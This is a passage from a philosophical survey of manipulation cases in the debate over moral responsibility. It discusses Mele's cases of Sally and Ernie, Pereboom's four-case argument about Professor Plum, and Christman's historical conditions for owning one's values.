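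Mele answers with the case of Phil, who has long believed on philosophical grounds that nobody is a fair target for such attitudes. Fischer and Ravizza's *Replies* (2000), part of an earlier exchange with Mele, discussed a character named Phil who was a committed hard determinist. In the 2025 version, Phil is a nice man who often builds houses for charity on weekends. One night surgeons implant the belief that he can deserve praise and blame after all, using a method that does not draw on his past experience. The next morning he goes off to build houses as usual and takes some credit for it. Mele doubts that most readers could be led to feel that Phil is not responsible for his good deed.

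Manipulators changed both Sally and Phil overnight, but Phil's surgeons left alone the kindness that takes him to the building site. In Sally's case, it seems to matter more that the manipulators replaced the values she acted from than that she missed out on a process of taking responsibility.

In 2021 Fischer, McKenna and Ishtiyaque Haji each published a critical notice of *Manipulated Agents*, and Mele replied to them together. Fischer (2021), in *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility*, agrees that responsibility is historical but prefers a positive condition. Haji accepts Mele's rationale for excusing people like Sally and would add a historical condition to judgments of practical rationality too. McKenna (2021), in *On Manipulated Agents and History-Sensitive Compatibilism*, suggests a modest positive requirement that the person have a past in which nothing, such as severe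 manipulation, has destroyed her responsibility. In a 2025 article, Mele considers a similar proposal and finds that it adds little to his own beyond the claim that a person must have acted at least once before.

McKenna also proposes that history should not matter for young children who are only beginning to be responsible. He writes that it is "just dumb luck what values they start with", so it can't matter how they got them. Mele replies with the case of Mickey, a nice little boy who is about to do the first thing for which he might be responsible. Manipulators give him a little rascal's values overnight, and in the morning he is gleefully unkind to someone. It seems unfair to blame him. Mickey had learned a little from the consequences of his actions, and so had some control over his old values, though not enough to be responsible for them. His new values were also very different, and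 he would probably not have been unkind without the manipulation.

Mele excuses Mickey even though Mickey doesn't meet the conditions of his principle, having had no long-standing values for which he was responsible. Mele's grounds for excusing people therefore go beyond the principle. These further grounds would presumably cover a Sally who was born kind, and they may help excuse Beth, but they are vaguer than the principle. Outside the laboratory, people commonly acquire very different values suddenly and act in ways they would not have acted without them, so a historicist has to rely on bypassing to distinguish manipulation from these other cases.

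### Is it still Sally?

Someone might object that Sally ceased to exist during the night and a different person woke up in her bed. Sally would then be innocent simply because someone else killed George, and we could learn nothing from the story about whether history is relevant.

The details of the story count against this. Sally keeps her body and her memories, and her desire surprises her because she remembers never having had one like it. When the manipulators restore her values that night, it is more natural to think that she wakes up the next day with a terrible memory than that she returns after a day of nonexistence. Wenzel believes that Mele defends himself successfully on this point. People would also still treat Sally as the same person on the morning of the murder, for example by holding her to her mortgage. When they call someone whose character has changed "a different person",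 they usually mean that he is very unlike his former self.

Wenzel makes a better suggestion on Frankfurt's behalf: Sally "is not herself" that day and so doesn't really identify with her desire. This explains the verdict without implying that Sally has ceased to exist. But as Wenzel recognizes, it requires reading Frankfurt's notion of identification as dependent on a person's history. Frankfurt said that the causes of a person's identifications are irrelevant, so accepting the suggestion would mean giving up the structural view.

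The objection also proves less than its supporters need it to. Suppose a new person did come into existence overnight. She would be like a minuteling with a longer life, and Mele is undecided about whether such beings are responsible. Her values would not have replaced any earlier values of her own, so there would be no obvious reason to call them foreign to her. Someone would still have wronged Sally, but the wrong would be closer to killing her than to giving her values that aren't her own.

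### Milder changes and earlier designs

Mele uses Sally's case to refute the claim that a person's history never affects her direct responsibility, and one counterexample is enough for that, however strange. He doesn't claim to have a full theory of responsibility. But few real people change as much as Sally does, and almost nobody changes overnight, so we may learn little from her case about ordinary influence. Mele's principle doesn't cover most people whose values changed gradually or only slightly, because they don't meet its conditions.

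A firmer verdict on Sally would also help. Björnsson's *Quality of will and radical value reversals* cites a survey that Mele reports in an appendix to the book. More people disagreed than agreed that the manipulated agent was responsible, but the average answer was a little over 3 on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 7 (strong agreement), which suggests a good deal of ambivalence.

Björnsson imagines Billy, a good parent of three children aged two, four and five. Manipulators secretly make Billy selfish overnight, and in the morning he sneaks off to play golf, leaving the children on their own. Billy seems blameless to Björnsson when he concentrates on the manipulation, but at least somewhat to blame when he concentrates on Billy's ability to have stayed at home.

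Björnsson's explanation is that blaming someone involves seeing a bad thing as the result of her poor will, and what people see as the cause of an event depends on what they are looking for. If lightning burns down a house, most people will say the lightning caused the fire, but a fire engineer may say the cause was the lack of a lightning rod. Billy's overnight reversal is so remarkable that it draws attention away from his selfishness, which then looks like only an intermediate step between the reversal and what he did. Björnsson thinks blame should be judged from the everyday perspective, which starts from what Billy cared about when he left. He would still blame Billy, but less than a man who had become selfish through years of bad choices.

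Cyr also prefers a reduced degree of responsibility. He imagines a man who is responsible for being despicable, undergoes a religious conversion, and then does something good. If transformative experiences are like manipulation, a historicist has to deny the man any credit, which seems too harsh. A standard structuralist has to give him as much credit as someone who spent years becoming good, which Cyr thinks is too generous. Cyr would give the convert some credit and Beth some responsibility, but less than if they had shaped their own values. A historicist can answer that the convert differs from Beth if he came to his new values by responding to something he took to be a reason. But not every conversion will fit that description, and for those that don't, Cyr's position looks more plausible than Mele's.

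None of this does much to weaken the 1995 account of ownership. That account doesn't require a radical reversal, so it applies to small changes as well as large ones. And a person can be partly to blame for acting on a value that is not her own, as Sally might be if she ignored her love for her father. Björnsson's argument gives a reason to blame Billy for going golfing, but no reason to think that the selfishness is his own.

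Any theory based on bypassing has more difficulty with a person whom someone designed before birth. Mele imagines Diana, a goddess who knows the laws of nature and the exact state of her deterministic universe. She designs a zygote to develop into a man named Ernie, who will perform a particular action thirty years later. This case is central to the zygote argument for incompatibilism. Ernie grows up normally and forms his values by ordinary means, so Diana never bypasses his capacities, and De Marco and Cyr conclude that a bypassing view cannot explain why he would not be fully responsible. Fischer tries to explain away the impression that he is not. Mele is undecided, and Wenzel quotes his remark that he would "love to see an argument" that convinces him Ernie is responsible for some of what he does.

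The result may well be acceptable as a claim about ownership. Ernie could question his values as he grew up, and he could revise them as well as anyone else in his world. If they are still not his own, it must be because Diana planned them. Mele's theory gives no weight to planning as such, and De Marco notes that it is also meant to cover changes that no manipulator caused.

### Learning that a value was never one's own

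On the historical view, Beth's new ranking of values was never hers, even while she was happily working late, because it came about through bypassing and she could not shed it. She learns this when she reads the invoice in December. If the clerk's mistake leads Ann to read an invoice with her name on it, she acquires a false belief about where her values came from, but she still owns them because their real history is unchanged.

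The brainwashers also could not make the new values Beth's own by making her indifferent to her past. Her indifference would support her keeping the new values, but if she couldn't shed it either, Mele's proviso would exclude it as another unsheddable product of bypassing.

The news could still make the value Beth's own from now on. Whether a value is unsheddable depends on the period in question, and before December she had no reason to try to shed hers. Now she may have both a reason and some means. She knows which of her priorities to suspect, and she could see a therapist or spend the spring with the friends she has been neglecting. If this would work, she can now shed the value, so it no longer meets Mele's definition of compulsion. That removes his objection to calling it her own, even if she chooses to keep working as she does.

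Mele's character Mabel can immediately undo any change a manipulator makes to her mind, and Cyr finds it plausible that she would be responsible for her actions whatever her history. An informed Beth with a good therapist resembles Mabel, though she would undo changes more slowly and less reliably. If Beth tries everything and fails, she is closer to Alice, who knew exactly where her craving came from but could not get rid of it.

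The ability to shed a value is hard to define. Mele proposed early on that a person has a desire autonomously only if she can shed it or does not rationally judge it best to do so. Weimer objects that this overlooks people who can no longer make that judgment. He describes a heroin addict with exceptional willpower and access to good treatment, who would manage to quit if she decided to. But heroin has left her unable to think rationally about whether she should, so she is as stuck as Alice.

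Weimer therefore requires that a person be able to recognize when new information calls for reconsidering a value, and to act on her conclusion. He imagines that someone shows Luther, on the eve of his refusal to recant, reliable evidence that a rebellious translator a generation earlier had inserted the biblical passages behind his views. If Luther could not take this in, or could not change his values once he had, Weimer would begin to doubt that Luther was governing himself. Luther's inflexibility had seemed compatible with autonomy only because nothing had yet come up that called for him to reconsider his values.

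Beth faces a similar test when she reads the invoice. She may be able to give up her devotion to philosophy, in that she would succeed if she tried, but be unable to seriously consider trying, because she judges every proposal by how much philosophy she would have to give up. By Weimer's stricter standard, she would then not govern herself in keeping the value. If she said that she had read the invoice and decided to carry on, this would be weak evidence that the value had become her own, unless she could also have decided to stop.

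## Pereboom's four-case argument and the replies to it

Mele excuses Sally because psychologists did something to her that does not happen to ordinary people. Derk Pereboom designed his four-case argument to show that no such difference matters. He starts with a man whom neuroscientists manipulate into committing murder, alters the story step by step until no manipulators remain, and argues that the man is no more responsible at the end than at the beginning. If Pereboom is right, nobody in a deterministic world deserves blame or praise for anything, so Ann deserves no more credit for her long hours than Beth does.

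### The four Professor Plums

In every case Professor Plum kills Ms. White for selfish reasons. Pereboom has reworded the cases over the years. Matheson (2015), in *In defence of the Four-Case Argument*, reproduces the versions from Pereboom's 2001 book *Living Without Free Will*, which in outline are these:

1. Neuroscientists created Plum and can control him directly with a radio-like technology. They press buttons just before he begins to think about his situation, which makes his reasoning self-interested, and they produce each of his mental states from moment to moment.
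2. Neuroscientists created Plum but cannot control him directly. They programmed him at the start of his life to weigh reasons in a way that is often, though not always, self-interested. In the circumstances he now faces, the program leads him to kill White.
3. Plum is an ordinary man whose home and community trained him rigorously to reason in this way. He was too young at the time to prevent the training or change it.
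4. Plum is an ordinary man who had a normal upbringing in a world where determinism is true. He has the same self-interested tendencies, and they lead to the same murder.

Pereboom designed the cases so that Plum satisfies the conditions leading compatibilists have proposed for acting freely. Plum acts in character and not from an irresistible desire, as compatibilists in the tradition of David Hume require. He wants to be moved by the desire that moves him, which meets Frankfurt's condition. His reasoning responds to reasons in Fischer and Ravizza's sense, since he would have decided differently in some situations where the selfish reasons were different. He can also understand moral reasons and regulate his behavior by them, as R. Jay Wallace requires, and he typically does so when the selfish reasons are weaker. Pereboom's list of conditions does not include historical ones like Mele's,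 but he argues separately that Plum can meet those too.

Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum is not responsible in Case 1, and he then compares each case with the next. Case 2 puts a delay between what the scientists do and what Plum does. Case 3 replaces their technology with an intensive upbringing, and Case 4 makes the upbringing normal. Pereboom thinks none of these changes could make Plum responsible, so he concludes that Plum is not responsible in Case 4 either.

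One objection is that other people control, program or train Plum in Cases 1 to 3, but nobody does in Case 4. Pereboom replies that Plum would still not be responsible if a machine that came into existence by chance produced the same states in him. A compatibilist could hold that manipulation by a machine or a person rules out responsibility even though determinism alone does not, but Pereboom thinks the only reason to do so would be to save compatibilism. In his view, the best explanation of why Plum is not responsible in these cases is that his action results from a deterministic process that goes back to factors beyond his control. The same is true of Plum in Case 4, and of everyone else in a deterministic world.

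Matheson thinks Pereboom doesn't need this last inference, because compatibilism is already false if the cases don't differ in any relevant way. Mickelson explains in *The Routledge Companion to Free Will* that without the inference, Pereboom could still conclude that nobody acts freely in a deterministic world, but not that determinism is the reason.

Case 1 has given Pereboom the most trouble. In *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument*, Demetriou (2010; the same philosopher as Mickelson) found a tension in the 2001 version. The scientists produce Plum's every state, yet Plum is also supposed to regulate his own behavior. If Plum controls what he does, the scientists make little difference, and a compatibilist can comfortably hold him responsible. If the scientists control it, Plum's own thoughts do not lead to one another or to the killing. He is then not acting at all,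 which would excuse him without implying anything about Case 4, where his thoughts do lead to his action.

In his 2014 book, Pereboom rewrote the case so that the scientists press a button once, just before Plum starts to reason, which strengthens his existing selfishness. Plum would not have killed White without this intervention. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom compares the effect to that of a disgusting smell, which can make people judge others more harshly, or of bad news, which can make them behave badly. Nobody thinks such influences stop people from being agents.

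Matheson thinks the new version is weaker, because compatibilists will find it hard to see what excuses this Plum. Plum often reasons selfishly without any help, and a motivational poster might have had the same effect as the button. Matheson would rather repair the old version by having the scientists monitor Plum and add only what each of his states needs to lead to the next one they want, much as a friend might keep badgering someone who has already half agreed to do something. This answers Demetriou, since Plum's thoughts now help to cause his later thoughts. But the less the scientists have to add, the more the repaired case resembles the new one, and the less obvious it is that Plum is not responsible.

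### Designing a whole life

Mele's zygote argument needs only one case, that of Ernie, whom the goddess Diana designed as a zygote to perform a particular action. In the full story, Ernie is mentally healthy and has excellent self-control. He deliberates well from good information, and he performs the action because he judges it best. If he has any values that he cannot shed, they play no part in motivating it. The argument then has two premises and a conclusion:

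1. Ernie does not act freely and is not morally responsible for anything he does.
2. Ernie's zygote has an unusual origin, but as far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, this does not set him apart in any important way from people who grow from ordinary zygotes under determinism.
3. So no human being who develops from a normal zygote in a deterministic universe is morally responsible for anything.

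Mele does not try to explain what Ernie lacks, so objections to Pereboom's explanation do not apply to Mele's argument. But, as Mickelson notes, this also means the argument cannot establish whether determinism or something else threatens freedom.

De Marco and Cyr call Ernie's story a case of "original design" and contrast it with mid-life manipulation, such as Sally's. A manipulated adult already has values, which the manipulator must erase or outweigh, and a developed ability to assess new ones. She may also remember having been different. Diana doesn't override anything in Ernie, because he doesn't exist until she has finished. His character develops as gradually as anyone's, and he has no earlier outlook to miss or try to recover. The same is true of Plum in Case 2.

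A compatibilist therefore can't excuse Ernie by appealing to bypassing. The contrast between Beth and Ernie also affects whether their values count as their own. Beth's new priorities seem foreign to her partly because they differ from the ones she had settled on after years of thought. Ernie had no earlier values, so his can't seem foreign in that way.

### Accepting that Plum is responsible

Most replies to these arguments are either hard-line or soft-line, to use Michael McKenna's standard labels. A hard-line reply accepts that the manipulated person is responsible, while a soft-line reply grants that he is not and names a relevant difference between him and ordinary people. The labels apply to each case separately, so someone can take a soft line on Sally and a hard line on Ernie.

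McKenna doubts that soft-line replies can succeed for long, because whenever a compatibilist names a condition that Plum fails to meet, Pereboom can write a new case in which Plum meets it. McKenna therefore takes a hard line, and he makes it easier to accept by reading the four cases backwards. He begins with Case 4, where Plum is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. An open-minded person who has not decided whether determinism rules out responsibility has no decisive reason to say that this Plum is not responsible, so she should be agnostic about him. If, as Pereboom holds, no relevant difference separates the cases, she should also be agnostic about Plum in Case 1.

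McKenna still has to explain why Case 1 seems so much clearer than Case 4. De Marco and Cyr report his suggestion that people's intuitions have evolved along with their ordinary practices and become "indecisive" when philosophers test them in very different circumstances. He also points to people, such as some new parents, who change radically in ways they neither foresaw nor controlled, but whom others still hold responsible.

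Pereboom replies that intuitions about ordinary cases should get no special weight in a debate about whether ordinary people are responsible. Most people enter the debate assuming that wrongdoers deserve blame. Some keep this assumption even when they consider that causes beyond our control determine everything we do, and Pereboom believes they have not faced up to what determinism implies. He uses the manipulation cases to make those implications easier to see.

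The claim that neighboring cases do not differ supports reasoning equally well in either direction between Case 1 and Case 4, so the dispute depends on which case's verdict is more secure. Matheson is a compatibilist, but he finds that his confidence about Case 4 does not carry over to the 2001 version of Case 1. McKenna can answer that he asks only for agnosticism. Pereboom admits that his argument is not "rationally coercive" and that a compatibilist is not irrational if her intuitions go the other way. Someone who starts out undecided about determinism could reasonably remain undecided after reading all four cases.

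Other philosophers look for a verdict between full responsibility and none. Montminy and Tinney, whose view De Marco and Cyr summarize, argue that Plum in Case 1 is less blameworthy than an ordinary murderer because it is harder for him to do the right thing, since he would refrain from killing for personal gain in only a small proportion of similar situations. But Patrick Todd uses partial excuses to argue against compatibilism. He argues that if Ernie is even somewhat less blameworthy because of Diana, so is everyone in a deterministic world, and that compatibilists cannot accept this. Justin Capes and Hannah Tierney each reply that compatibilists can accept it, because determinism could reduce the blame people deserve without removing it.

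Sofia Jeppsson gives another hard-line reply. She thinks the Plum stories mislead because readers see Plum only from the outside, as a link in a causal chain. Suppose Plum learns that scientists programmed him, but not what the program will lead him to do. He still has to decide whether to murder White for the money, and what he has learned gives him no reason to prefer either option. If he refuses to choose because any choice would be the program's, he has in effect chosen to let White live. He therefore has good reason to ignore the program when deciding. Jeppsson argues that other people should usually see him in the same way, since both friendship and everyday conversation require us to consider people's options as they do. She thinks the impression that Plum is not responsible goes away from that perspective.

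Her account of Plum's deliberation is convincing, but it applies less clearly to other people's judgments of him. Plum ignores the program because he has a decision to make and the program can't help him make it. Someone who considers the murder a year later wants to know whether he deserves blame, and the program may well be relevant to that. Moore also argues against emphasizing the agent's internal perspective in these cases. Her account also fits Beth less well than Plum, because after finding the invoice Beth may have to decide whether to keep the value it concerns.

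### Whether Plum acts for himself in Case 1

Soft-line replies to Pereboom often focus on Case 1, where the scientists interfere most directly. Fischer, in *Review of Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life, by Derk Pereboom*, is not sure that Plum escapes responsibility even there. If the scientists give Plum a strong but resistible urge, Fischer thinks he may be responsible, though much less blameworthy than an ordinary murderer. For readers who are sure that Plum is not responsible, Fischer also offers a soft-line reply based on his and Ravizza's requirement that a responsible person own the mechanism, or way of deliberating, that he acts from. Fischer suggests that in Case 1 the scientists have replaced Plum's mechanism with another, whereas in Case 2 they leave him alone after programming him, and he comes to take responsibility for the way he reasons. Everyone starts from dispositions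 they did not choose, and Fischer thinks Plum in Case 2 is no different.

Pereboom replies that the button does not give Plum a new mechanism. People often behave worse after hearing that their team has lost, and a philosopher may be more generous on the day a journal accepts her paper, but nobody says that they are acting from someone else's mechanism. If a brief outside influence were enough to make a mechanism no longer a person's own, ordinary people would constantly lose responsibility for what they do, which Fischer would not want to accept.

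Pereboom adds invented numbers to show that the urge is not irresistible. The scientists calculate that it will take exactly 15 "egoistic strength units" to ensure that Plum decides to kill White, and they induce exactly 15 because extra units are expensive. If Plum had just received an unexpectedly large raise, it would have taken 16 units, and he would have let White live. His reasoning is therefore sensitive to his circumstances in the way Fischer requires. The philosopher Eddy Nahmias suspected that readers excuse Plum because they assume that the scientists would have increased the dose if necessary. Pereboom answers by stipulating that their equipment can't produce more than 15 units.

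These details make it difficult for Fischer to say that Plum's mechanism is not his own. But they also make Plum look more like Mele's snacker Carl, who is responsible for giving in to an implanted urge because he could have resisted it. Pereboom can reply that the scientists knew 15 units would be enough, whereas Carl usually resists. An incompatibilist will find that difference decisive, but a compatibilist may not, since even in Case 4 someone who knew all the facts and laws of nature could have predicted the murder.

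Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, argues more radically that in the new Case 1 Plum does not decide to kill White at all. His argument draws on a problem in defining intentional action. Many philosophers think that an intentional action is behavior that a person's beliefs, desires or intentions cause in the right way. Donald Davidson showed why "in the right way" is needed with the example of a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope. The thought of letting go upsets the climber so much that he loses his grip. His desire causes him to drop the other man, but he doesn't do it intentionally.

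Christopher Peacocke described another way the causal route can go wrong. A neurophysiologist reads someone's intentions from his brain and decides on one occasion to produce the nerve impulses needed to carry them out. The person moves as he intended, but whether he moves depends on the neurophysiologist's decision, and many philosophers conclude that the movement is not his own intentional action. Buckareff thinks Plum's case has the same structure. Plum intends to make up his mind about White, and the scientists detect this and intervene in his brain to ensure that he decides as they want. An agent must guide the process he begins, and in Buckareff's view the scientists have taken over the guidance. A prosthetic that replaced damaged brain tissue and helped Plum decide would be different, because it would be a working part of him with no intentions of its own.

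If Buckareff is right, readers excuse Plum in Case 1 because he never made the decision, and we can't infer anything about Case 4, where he did. But the comparison with the neurophysiologist is inexact, because the neurophysiologist takes over after the person has finished deliberating and supplies the movement himself, whereas Plum's scientists press a button before Plum begins, and Plum then weighs the reasons and reaches a conclusion. A colleague who knows Plum very well might tell him about a pay cut at exactly the moment when it will make him selfish enough to kill. The colleague's intention would also help determine the outcome, yet Plum would still seem to make the decision. Buckareff would have to explain why acting directly on Plum's neurons makes such a difference.

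His argument also doesn't apply to Case 2, where the scientists never intervene in a decision, and he restricts it to direct manipulation. Pereboom has held since 2001 that the four-case argument could start from Case 2 if Case 1 failed. Fischer and Buckareff therefore weaken the argument's first step, but a compatibilist who relies on them still has to address Case 2. Fischer accepts that Plum is responsible in that case.

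### Manipulation without determinism

Matt King and Stephen Kearns have raised more general problems for manipulation arguments. Kearns argues that if the manipulation takes away the victim's responsibility, then the victim differs in a relevant way from ordinary people. If it does not, it should be possible to describe other determined agents who are not manipulated but still seem not to be responsible. Kearns offers some examples, but the agents in them don't seem to lack responsibility. King similarly argues that people excuse Plum because of the manipulation, so they have no reason to extend the verdict to a case without any.

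Matheson replies with Pereboom's case of a machine that no one designed. If Plum still seems blameless when such a machine induces his states, the reaction does not depend on manipulators. Todd, whose reply Matheson reports, suggests that people might need the manipulation to see that Plum isn't responsible, even though it isn't the reason he isn't responsible. Matheson objects that someone who believes Plum is blameless only because of the manipulation, and then learns that it is irrelevant, no longer has any reason for her belief. That is true if the manipulation was her only reason, but Pereboom hopes it will draw her attention to the fact that the causes of Plum's decision were beyond his control. This works only if she sees that fact as an excuse once she notices it, and a natural compatibilist doesn't.

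Stories without determinism raise a different difficulty. In Mele's variant of Case 2, Plum's program has a tiny chance every few seconds of incapacitating him. It never does, and he kills White. His action was no longer inevitable, but that small chance hardly seems to make him responsible. De Marco and Cyr describe a more elaborate case, adapted from Mele, about a kind woman named Paru whose manipulators change her much as Sally's changed Sally. It is undetermined until the last moment whether she will kill her neighbor Peter, kill his twin brother Pecker, or pass out, and she kills Peter.

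Many readers will excuse Paru too. This is a problem for at least some libertarians, the incompatibilists who think people do sometimes act freely, because Paru had the kind of open alternatives they consider important. It is less of a problem for Pereboom, who thinks it very unlikely that people would deserve blame or praise even if determinism were false. But if Plum is blameless in Mele's variant, Pereboom can't explain this by saying that a deterministic process produced the murder. We may then doubt whether that is the best explanation in the original cases. Indeterministic stories like these help compatibilists less with Ernie's case. De Marco and Cyr know of only one detailed indeterministic version of an original-design case, and they think it is difficult to write one in which the victim meets libertarian conditions and still seems blameless.

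### What the argument shows about values

Even if Pereboom's argument succeeds, its conclusion is about desert. Fischer quotes Pereboom's definition, on which a person is responsible for an action if it is "hers in such a way that she would deserve" blame or praise for it. The desert is basic, meaning that she would deserve blame simply for knowingly doing wrong, not because blaming her would have good effects. But the definition leaves room for an action to be hers in other ways, and it concerns actions, not values.

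Pereboom believes most of what people care about would survive the loss of desert. Fischer particularly admires his treatment of love. Parents love their children deeply, but this love does not seem to depend on free will, and Pereboom thinks much the same is true of other kinds of love. He also gives accounts of deliberation and meaning in life that don't require anyone to deserve anything.

Suppose Ann reads Pereboom's book and finds it completely convincing. She stops believing that she deserves praise for her devotion to philosophy, or that her less hardworking colleagues deserve blame. She can still value philosophy in Mele's thin sense, because that requires only a positive motivation toward it and the belief that it is good, and neither depends on what she deserves.

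Pereboom thinks that determinism threatens some moral judgments. If Plum could not have done otherwise, it may be a mistake to tell him that he ought not to have killed White, because this demands something he could not have done. But we can still say that it would be better if people did not kill for money, and we can recommend that Plum not do so in the future. Ann's belief that philosophy is worthwhile is an evaluation of this kind, and it does not demand anything that someone might be unable to do.

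If nobody deserves anything in the basic sense, a person who writes mainly to deserve admiration, or who spends years making sure that an enemy gets what he deserves, cannot achieve her end as she understands it. The problem is the end itself, not how she acquired it, so it would be the same whether she picked up her desire for revenge from her parents or a hypnotist implanted it.

The argument also gives no basis for distinguishing Beth from Ann. If determinism is true and Pereboom is right, Beth no more deserved credit for her old, balanced life than she does for her new one. When she finds the invoice, she learns who changed her priorities and why, but she doesn't lose any basic desert, since she never had any. Someone who accepts Pereboom's conclusion can still think that the invoice gives Beth a special reason for concern, but that reason must rest on something other than basic desert.

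The conclusion that no value is anyone's own would require a further premise connecting ownership with desert or with the source of the value. One candidate is that a value is a person's own only if its causes do not go back to factors beyond her control. Together with determinism, this implies that nobody has any values of her own. A stricter requirement, borrowed from Galen Strawson, could support the same conclusion without assuming determinism. As Mickelson explains, Strawson thinks that free action would require a person to have originated her own nature, which only a being that created itself from nothing could do. No such being is possible, whatever the laws of nature are. Mickelson and Neil Levy suggest that this problem, which they call constitutive luck, may be the real lesson of the manipulation cases, rather than determinism. Constitutive luck is luck in the traits and dispositions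 that make someone the kind of person she is.

Strawson's requirement applies to free action, and extending it to ownership would take a further argument. If it did extend to ownership, a father's love for his daughter would not be his own, because he did not create the self that loves her. Calling Beth's new priorities "not her own" would also be useless as a complaint, since the same would be true of her old priorities and of Ann's. Someone could accept these consequences and say that people have never had values of their own. But Pereboom's argument supports that view only if we already believe that owning a value requires being its ultimate source.

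The four cases don't readily support a parallel argument about ownership, which would start from the judgment that Plum's selfishness is not his own in Case 1 and extend it to Case 4. In the 2014 version, that judgment fails even in Case 1, because Plum is often selfish without the scientists' help, and they only make him more so for a moment. The judgment is more plausible in the 2001 version, where they produce his every state. But they stop doing this in Case 2, and although Pereboom argues that the change makes no difference to what Plum deserves, it could still affect whether his selfishness is his own. Also, the dean's brainwashers erased a settled outlook that Beth had worked out for herself, and no one does this to Plum in any of the four cases.

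## Christman's test: would the person reject the value on learning its history?

Someone who accepts Pereboom's conclusion but still thinks Beth has a complaint about her new values must base that complaint on something other than desert. John Christman's theory would base it on Beth's own judgment. On his view, roughly, a value is a person's own if she would not reject it on learning how she came to have it. Her history matters because she would be reacting to it, but even a very bad history does not make a value foreign unless learning of it would turn her against the value.

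### Dworkin's requirement

Christman started from a problem that Gerald Dworkin had already tried to solve. In the 1970s, Dworkin developed a theory much like Frankfurt's, and it faced the same objection about implanted endorsement. He therefore required "procedural independence", meaning that a person's identification with her desires counts only if nobody has influenced it in a way that makes the process of identifying alien to her. A logic teacher and a hypnotist may both influence how someone reflects, but the teacher improves her critical faculties and the hypnotist subverts them.

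Procedural independence concerns how people come to endorse their desires and puts no limit on what they endorse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) contrasts it with substantive independence, which some philosophers also require for autonomy. They would deny that a person living under someone else's command is autonomous, even if she freely chose that life.

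If the brainwashers installed Beth's approval of her long days, that approval lacks procedural independence. But they may have changed only what she cares about and left her to approve of the result with her ordinary powers of reflection. It is then unclear whether they subverted those powers or only changed the values she reflects on. Dworkin's distinction needs a principle for separating good influences from bad ones, and Christman looked for it in the person's own attitude to those influences.

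### The 1991 conditions

Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) discusses a woman who comes home from a religious cult reciting its creed, with little sign of her former self. As Jennings (1996), in *The concept of autonomy*, explains, she may identify completely with her new desires, so a theory like Frankfurt's has to call them hers. The creed may be bizarre, but plenty of people hold bizarre religious beliefs that are clearly their own. What seems wrong is how she acquired it. Christman concluded that a desire is autonomous if the person was in a position to resist its development and did not. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the three conditions that spell this out. In paraphrase, they are:

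1. The person attended to the process by which the desire developed and did not resist it, or she would not have resisted it if she had attended to it.
2. Her lack of resistance did not come about, or would not have, under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection.
3. The reflection involved is minimally rational and free of self-deception.

The first condition alone rules out Beth's new ranking of values. She could not resist a process she knew nothing about, so we have to ask whether she would have resisted if she had watched the brainwashers at work. She surely would have, given how firmly she had rejected such a life. The second condition covers people who don't resist because something has weakened their ability to reflect. If a cult kept its recruits exhausted, for example, their consent would not count even if they gave it at every step of their conversion.

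The third condition, minimal rationality, is a low standard. A minimally rational person does not act on inconsistencies among her beliefs and preferences that she could easily bring to mind. She may lack relevant facts and, like most people, have deeper inconsistencies. Christman kept the standard low because he thought autonomy was about governing oneself, not being clever. He also shared Isaiah Berlin's fear of rulers who override people's actual wishes in the name of what their "real" selves want. Jennings doubts that Berlin's warning is relevant, since a correct standard can still be dangerous when a government applies it, but he also prefers the low standard.

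Christman also uses these last two conditions to answer the objection that each endorsement needs another endorsement behind it. This regress arises only if an approval needs a further preference to make it authentic. Christman holds instead that an approval is authentic if the person gives it with adequate self-awareness and minimal rationality.

Mele's main criticism was that Christman's conditions concern only how a desire began. He distinguishes between developing a desire autonomously, continuing to have it autonomously, and being autonomous about its influence on what one does. As Weimer notes, a desire that met Christman's conditions would count as autonomous for as long as it lasted, so Alice's craving for heroin would still count after she had come to want it gone. Even the rationality requirement applied only to reflection on the desire's development. Christman told Mele in correspondence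 that he wanted to require present rationality as well, and Mele called this a step in a promising direction.

Mele also questioned Christman's claim that compulsive desires are a problem because they usually conflict with the person's other desires. Christman's example was a sprinter who cannot help wanting to run when the starter's pistol fires. This desire doesn't threaten her autonomy, because it fits her plans, but a compulsive desire not to run would. Mele imagines that a shout from the crowd gives the sprinter a weak, fleeting desire to stay where she is. Spectators have played pranks on her before, so she has a policy of ignoring such shouts, and she runs. He doesn't see how merely having the contrary desire makes her any less autonomous in wanting to run. The case would be different if she judged it best not to run and couldn't control her desire to start. If Mele is right, conflict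 is a poor sign that a desire is foreign. Nor can we reliably tell that a desire is someone's own because nothing conflicts with it, since the brainwashers erased everything that competed with Beth's new ranking.

### From the process to the value

In his reply to Mele, *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), Christman admitted that two problems remained. First, he might love being able to play the piano but hate the methods his teacher used. If he would have resisted those methods on reflection, the 1991 conditions imply that he is not autonomous with respect to a skill he treasures. Second, irrelevant accidents can affect how a person would react in an imagined situation. Beth might react badly to learning the history of her values only because a journal had rejected her paper that morning.

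In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman later changed the test to depend on the person's attitude to the trait in light of its history, rather than her attitude to the history itself. He imagines a woman who discovers that she remains devoted to her revolutionary activities only because she was once kidnapped and tortured, which she had suppressed from memory. If she would disavow her devotion on realizing this, her autonomy is in doubt. But if someone thinks her upbringing was too strict and still accepts how she turned out, her character is her own.

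He also replaced resistance with alienation, which involves feeling as well as judgment. A person is alienated from a trait, in his sense, if she feels bad about it, feels constricted by it as though by an external force, and wants to repudiate it and change it as far as possible. A person who isn't alienated from a trait may still accept it with some irony or regret rather than wholeheartedly, though she must do more than admit that she has it. Christman added that an autonomous person must be able to change any traits she is alienated from, so Alice no longer counts as autonomous in her craving.

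The test depends on how the person would react if she learned the value's history, whether or not she ever does. Dworkin's revised theory of 1988 required only that she be able to ask whether to identify with her reasons for acting. Christman thinks this is too weak, because someone could have this ability, never use it, and keep acting from traits she would find unacceptable if she used it.

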